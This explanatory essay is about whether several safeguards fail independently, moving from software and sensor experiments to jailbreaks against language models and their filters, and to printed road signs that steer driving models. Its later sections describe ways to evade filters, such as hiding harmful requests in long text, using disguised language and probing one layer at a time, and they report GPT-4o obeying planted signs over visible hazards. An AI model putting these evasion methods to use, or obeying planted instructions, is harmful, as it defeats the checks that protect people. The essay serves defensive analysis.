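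*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 random tests, the programs ran on a million further inputs. Six never failed on these inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1% of them.

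Of the million inputs, 1,255 caused more than one program to fail. Knight and Leveson's figures imply that about 126 would have done so if the programs had failed independently. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Some of the overlaps were complete. One program from California failed on all 323 inputs that a program from Virginia failed on. The California program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably not have shared any failures.

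Programmers who had never met made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders relative to the point being checked. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, much as Eckhardt and Lee's theory assumes.

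The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students argued that the programmers had worked too informally and that the programs had not been tested enough. They also said that a later experiment at UCLA had produced different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The later UCLA experiment counted identical faults but did not test whether failures were independent, which matters because programs can fail on the same input through faults that look unrelated. Knight and Leveson also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to write different programs.

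Their reply gives only one side of the dispute, but they could also point to a separate experiment led by NASA. Its 20 programs were developed through a process similar to UCLA's, and their failures were not independent either. One of the critics belonged to the group that reached this conclusion.

Using several programs still reduced failures on average in the experiment. Single programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and groups of three with a majority vote failed on 0.004%. Results varied widely, though, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that the programs did not fail independently on the problem they studied.

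Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming failures are independent in systems that need very low failure rates. Interest in using multiple versions of a program has nevertheless returned, according to Shape of Code, because language models have made them much cheaper to write. It is an open question how often programs from the same model would share mistakes.

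### Guarantees that limit the number of bad sensors

Some methods for combining sensors offer a guarantee without assuming that the sensors fail independently. In 1990, the computer scientist Keith Marzullo described one for sensors that each report a range meant to contain the true value. If at most *f* of *n* sensors are wrong, at least *n* − *f* of the ranges contain the true value. The method therefore reports the smallest interval that contains every value lying in at least *n* − *f* ranges.

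Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a car 20 m ahead, and a fusion step keeps only the values that lie in at least two of their ranges. This works if at most one sensor is wrong. If the sensors report 19–21 m, 19.5–20.5 m and 28–30 m, the result is 19.5–20.5 m, and the false reading has no effect. But if an attacker makes two of them report 28–30 m and 28.5–29.5 m, the result is 28.5–29.5 m, and the fusion step discards the correct reading.

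In 2014, Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues studied this kind of fusion with an attacker who controls some of the sensors and wants to avoid detection. They showed that the order in which the sensors report matters, because an attacker who controls one of the last to report can see the earlier readings before choosing a false one. Their guarantee holds only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors.

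Such a limit is plausible if the attacker has to break into each sensor separately or aim a different laser at each, but much less so if one object can affect them all, as Cao and colleagues showed for camera and lidar.

The misshapen cone also shows a problem with relying on the number of sensors. The lidar measures the cone's distance correctly and only the object detector that uses its data fails, so Marzullo's method would not flag the reading as faulty. Adding a second lidar with the same detector would increase *n*, but the same cone might fool both.

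### Combining weak defences for image classifiers

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), Warren He and colleagues tested whether several weak defences could make a strong one. They attacked three combinations of defences for image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a whole picture. The first combined two ways of simplifying an image, reducing the number of colours and smoothing the picture. The second used a group of classifiers that specialised in different sets of labels. The third combined three separately developed detectors of adversarial images.

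An attacker who knew about all the defences could still defeat each combination with small changes to the image. As with the cone, the attacker combined everything the attack had to fool in a single objective. The defences' different designs did not make them much harder to fool together.

In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues also defeated 13 newer defences whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. One of these defences trained several networks to make more varied predictions, which was meant to keep an image that fooled one network from fooling the rest.

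These attacks were digital, and the attackers knew the defences in detail. The attacks don't prove that every combination of weak defences must fail, but they are a good reason not to treat differences in the defences' designs as evidence of security until someone has attacked the whole combination.

### Why another safeguard can still help

If an attack has to get past every safeguard, adding another can't increase the number of inputs that succeed unless it changes how the others work. This can happen, as when attackers used the safeguard CARLO to make a vehicle reject real cars. A safeguard that can only raise an alarm avoids this problem but may cause more false alarms.

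In the example with 1,000 inputs, suppose each new safeguard fails on a random 10%, independently of the others. On average, one safeguard leaves 100 successful inputs, two leave 10, three leave one and four leave 0.1. With four safeguards, there is about a 90% chance that no input gets past all of them.

Real attackers usually have far more than 1,000 inputs to choose from. With a trillion, it would take 12 such safeguards to leave one successful input on average. If each safeguard failed on only one input in 1,000, four would be enough. This calculation assumes that safeguards fail independently, which the software experiments give little reason to expect, but it shows that a few strong safeguards can block as many inputs as many weak ones.

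*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) distinguishes between merely developing safeguards separately, requiring them to use different methods, and designing each to cover the weaknesses of the others. It recommends the last for defence in depth, so that each layer is strongest against the threats most likely to get through the rest. For a vehicle whose detectors miss misshapen cones, this favours adding a check for blocked laser pulses over adding a second detector trained on the same kind of data.

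Such a check might make the attack impossible, because any object of the cone's size that fools the detectors may also cast a recognisable shadow in the lidar data.

Even if some attack can defeat every safeguard, adding a safeguard may make that attack much harder to find. How much harder depends on whether the attacker can work on each safeguard separately. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations. But if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief can solve the dials one at a time in at most 30 attempts. Each extra dial then adds at most ten attempts instead of multiplying the maximum by ten.

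The layered boards are partly like the lock that clicks, because the attacker can adjust the colours for the camera alone. The misshapen cone is not like that lock, but a search that follows gradients can still find a suitable shape, because the gradients show at each step which changes would lower both scores together. An attacker without gradients has to rely much more on trial and error, so the second detector may be a serious obstacle to them.

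A new safeguard can also force attackers to invent a different technique, as radar did, but they may have to invent it only once. Littlewood and Strigini point out that once someone discovers a security hole, intruders may exploit it intensively until the owner fixes it. If thousands of cars run the same software, one successful attack design could threaten many of them.

### What testing would have to measure

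Random tests can give a useful upper limit on how often a system fails by accident. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system has to handle about 4,600 random inputs without a failure before its developers can be 99% confident that it fails on no more than one in 1,000. For a limit of one in 10,000, it has to handle about 46,000.

These numbers are much less helpful against an attacker. If there are a billion equally common inputs, a system that fails on one in 1,000 still has a million inputs that defeat it. Even a failure rate of one in a million leaves 1,000.

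Researchers would need to attack each safeguard alone and then both together to learn whether the second helps against attacks, using the same search method and the same limits on what the attacker can change and know. They should measure how much effort each search takes as well as how often it succeeds. If defeating either safeguard alone takes 1,000 attempts and defeating both together takes 2,000, the second has added little. If defeating both takes a million, the second is valuable even though the pair can still be defeated.

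Studies of attacks on vehicles provide only part of this information, because they mostly report success rates after a fixed amount of searching. A plot of the success rate against the number of attempts, with and without the added safeguard, would be more informative.

How exact a successful input has to be also matters. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment that reran faulty programs on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail. The chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. If an attack works only at one exact distance and angle, the car's motion may be enough to defeat it. But attackers can look for more robust solutions, as the researchers did when they optimised the cone for many positions.

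A failed search for an attack doesn't prove that the safeguards share no weakness. The genetic algorithm succeeded in 9% of scenes with the misshapen cone, so someone who had tried nothing else might have thought the detectors were fairly secure. A claim that two safeguards resist attack should state which searches the testers tried, what they knew about the system, and how long they searched.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is still the right way to reason about such a system, even though attacks are deliberate, because the owner doesn't know who will attack, what they will know, or how much time they will spend. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, by Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, also includes the attacker's effort in its models. Exact numbers may be impossible to obtain, but a developer can still ask which of two designs would take more effort to defeat,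 and for which kinds of attacker.

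## When a jailbreak must get past both the model and its filter

A jailbreak is a request written so that a language model gives a harmful answer its developer trained it to withhold. Several developers now also use a filter, a separate classifier that screens requests, answers or both, so a jailbreak has to get past the filter as well as the model. Developers have begun to measure their safeguards by how many hours an attacker needs to defeat them, which studies of vehicles rarely do.

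### The layers, and what an attacker needs from them

A harmful request may meet four safeguards. An input filter checks it before the model answers. If the request passes, the model may still refuse, as its developer trained it to. If the model starts to answer, an output filter checks the text as it appears and can cut it off. Afterwards, the company may review the account's activity and ban the user. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes similar layers for GPT-6 Astra: trained refusals, classifiers, offline detection and the disruption of threats.

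The system blocks an exchange if any layer flags it, so the attacker has to fool every layer, just as someone hiding a cone has to fool both sensors under the "either" rule. As in the vehicle, each layer adds false alarms, which here are refusals of harmless requests. But a needless refusal is usually just a nuisance, while needless braking on a motorway can cause a crash, so developers of language models can adopt the stricter rule more easily.

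The answer must also be useful to the attacker. Disguising a question well enough to fool the filter may also confuse the model into giving a vague or wrong answer.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, are mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, where one strategy works on most harmful requests in a domain. They argue that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't check whether they were right. In a simplified model, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten such answers in a row is

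0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the steps are no longer independent. If the strategy works for one question, it will probably work for the others.

### Filters trained from a list of rules

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. A model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers for each category. Software translates and paraphrases the examples or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the team trains the filters on the results, along with harmless text. To cover a new threat, the team can change the list and generate new examples.

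The input filter checks the whole request. The output filter checks only the answer, and after each token (a word or part of one) it estimates whether the full answer will be harmful.

The team tested a prototype by red-teaming, which means asking people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400) looking for a single strategy that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, though nine reached that level on more than six questions.

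The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict for everyday use. In one report, the output filter flagged the harmful answers, but a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag, which made the report look at first like a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues then tried a random sample of the participants' prompts with different layers switched on.

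| Safeguards in place | Prompts that produced a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Trained refusal | About 14% |
| Trained refusal and input filter | 2% |
| Trained refusal and both filters | 0.5% |

Even with no safeguards, only about one prompt in six produced a harmful answer. The researchers think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get past the filters.

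The table probably makes trained refusal look weaker than it is, since people wrote these prompts for a model that already had it. It may also make the filters look stronger than they are against a determined attacker, because the sample contains many failed attempts, while an attacker who finds one prompt that works can reuse it.

The team later built cheaper filters that refused far fewer harmless requests. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against a model with trained refusal alone, compared with 4.4% when it also had the filters. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

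### Four people who passed the public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants who got past at least one question and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their strategies to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

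The earlier test had found no universal jailbreak in a similar number of hours. Both results can be right, because the questions were different and the outcome depends partly on who takes part. Together they show that several thousand hours without finding a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists.

Anthropic gives two reasons why the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as it found them.

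### Why the newer filter examines the request and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless text so that the input filter didn't recognise it. They could also get the model to answer in disguised language that seemed harmless to the output filter, which checked the answer without access to the request.

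The newer design uses an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then checks the answer in the context of that request. Disguised language is easier to recognise when the filter also has the text that set up the disguise.

Disguises also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score 25%, so the first attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about 85%. The researchers warn that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

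Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the team also built a cascade in which a small classifier checks every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a larger one.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

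The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost relative to older filters | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
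| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer systems save a lot of computation, but the evidence that they are more secure is weaker because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the older filters' rate, 226,000 attempts would turn up about four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and would turn up two or fewer by luck about one time in five. For the final version, the expected number is 3.7, and one or none would turn up by luck about one time in nine. The newer systems look better when taken together, but they protected different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

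Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025. The improvement in the table is smaller, from 0.073% to 0.05%, and the final version refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found no universal jailbreak. They had also found none for the two-stage cascade that gave answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final version may have similar weaknesses that the participants missed.

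The final version also shares a weakness with cascaded fusion in cars. The second classifier examines only the exchanges that the probe flags. The probe's threshold can be low, since a flag only leads to another check, but an attacker who keeps the probe's score below that threshold doesn't have to fool the second classifier.

### How different a filter is from the model it protects

The filters in these systems are closely related to the models they protect. Anthropic made the first prototype's filters by further training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were used to protect. A model and a filter trained on much of the same data may misinterpret the same requests.

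*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two language models both answered an ordinary question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Buying a filter from another company might therefore help less than one would expect.

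*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In its experiments, language models judging other models' answers gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. A filter might likewise be too lenient towards a model similar to itself, though grading an answer's quality is a different task from detecting harm.

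Cunningham and colleagues provide more direct evidence from about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model. They compared how the probe and two separate classifiers ranked these exchanges by how suspicious they seemed. The two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with that of a separate classifier. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers.

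Although the probe is attached to the protected model and learned from the same kind of data as the other classifiers, it added more new information than another standalone classifier did. A safeguard's independence may therefore depend more on how it gets its evidence than on whether it is a separate program. But these were recorded attacks, and none was designed to fool this particular combination.

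Differences between the filter and the model can also help an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that an attacker might communicate with a capable model in a language or code that a weaker filter doesn't understand. Making the filter as capable as the model would close this gap, but would cost more and might make their mistakes more alike.

### How long outside experts needed

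By the time it published its report, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The time needed to find one had risen sharply in some cases. In two tests of protections against biological misuse, on systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the second. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak.

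The institute attributes the progress to additional layers, including filters and better safety training, and to companies' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks. It found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack.

Protection also varies widely by subject, because a company may build a filter for one kind of harm and not for others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, gives figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. An average over all subjects would hide this difference, and the biology figure alone would make a system look better protected than it is.

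The seven hours can't be compared with the 1,736 hours from Anthropic's tests, because the first figure is the time one expert effort took to succeed and the second is the combined time of many participants, most of whom found nothing serious. Seven hours is a short time for an organised group with the right skills, though the institute expects a novice to need far longer.

A later test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took about as long. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

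OpenAI has since put much more automated effort into searching for universal jailbreaks. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a chip for AI computing. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, adds a countermeasure and tests again.

On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures seem to cover only the model's trained refusal, so they don't show how many of the remaining 8.5% would also get past the filters. The two layers might miss the same requests or quite different ones.

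According to the September 2026 system card for Astra, OpenAI checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new automated attacks. Only the new attacks can reveal weaknesses the company didn't already know about. None of these figures measures how many hours an outside expert would need to defeat all of Astra's layers together, which would be the closest equivalent to the institute's results.

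### What the comparison with driving gets right

Like the misshapen cone, a jailbreak is a single input that has to fool several safeguards, and the attacker can search for one that fools them all. Anthropic described its system's layers to participants in its first test, so they could plan for the filters as well as the model.

An outsider attacking a commercial language model usually knows less about it than Cao and colleagues knew about their detectors, and has no gradients to follow, so the search is more like the genetic algorithm that hid the cone in only 9% of scenes. If a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone running the model can switch off the filter, and the UK AI Security Institute says basic techniques can cheaply remove the trained refusals too.

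But an attacker can make many more attempts against a language model than against a vehicle with printed cones or drones. In the test of Anthropic's final version, participants made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. One person making 100 attempts a day would need more than five years to reach that total. Yet the successful attack took only 30 hours to find, so an average over all attempts is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do.

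Failed attempts may also show the attacker which layer blocked the request, because a refusal in the model's own words looks different from an answer that the filter cuts off mid-sentence. The attacker could then work on that layer separately, much as someone can solve a combination lock one dial at a time if each dial clicks at the right number.

However, failed attempts leave records. A company can investigate an account that keeps triggering its filters and may be able to ban the user before an attack succeeds. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, so an attacker's early failures can make later attempts harder. By contrast, when a cone fails to fool one car, the next car is no harder to fool unless the cars share information about the attempt.

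Companies can also repair a hosted model quickly. Once Anthropic or OpenAI updates a filter on its own servers, every user's requests go through the new version. A carmaker would have to test an update to driving software for safety and then install it on every vehicle. But even a quick repair may come too late if the attacker already has the few answers they needed.

The biggest difference is what limits the attacker. The cone had to be a solid object shaped much like an ordinary cone, while a prompt can be very long and in any language or style. The prompt's main limit is that the model must still understand it and give a useful answer. This limit may weaken as models improve, because they may be able to follow more elaborate disguises.

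This also makes it harder to find a defence like the check for a cone's lidar shadow, because harmful text has no property that is physically impossible to disguise. The probe may be the closest equivalent. A model has to work out a harmful answer before it can write it in code, and this may leave traces in its activations, though no law of physics guarantees them.

### Printed signs that a driving model obeys

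Some experimental vehicles decide what to do using a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. This makes them vulnerable to written instructions in the scene. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs designed to make such models give unsafe commands. The attack succeeded on 81.8% of recorded images when GPT-4o was the model in a driving system called DriveLM.

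Printed signs also worked in tests on a small robot car with a front camera. Another robot blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. With GPT-4o, the system told the car to proceed in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the other robot and 92.5% when the sign stood to one side. Without a sign, it made this error in 4.3% of cases. The signs worked less well on InternVL, a smaller model with published weights, where the corresponding rates were 54% and 42%.

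These failures had a different cause from the hidden cone failure. In one example, GPT-4o's output described the robot ahead and mentioned the risk of a collision but still told the car to proceed because of the sign, so better object detection wouldn't have prevented the error.

A filter that removed all text from the camera image would stop the attack, but the car would also miss real road signs and a road worker's handwritten directions. Burbano and colleagues argue that the vehicle instead has to judge whether an instruction suits the situation.

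The study did not attack lidar or test a vehicle that combined lidar with the camera. Ink on a flat sign would hardly change the distances a lidar measures, so a separate emergency brake using those distances could still have stopped the car. If the lidar data had gone only into the same language model as the image, the sign might have overridden them too.
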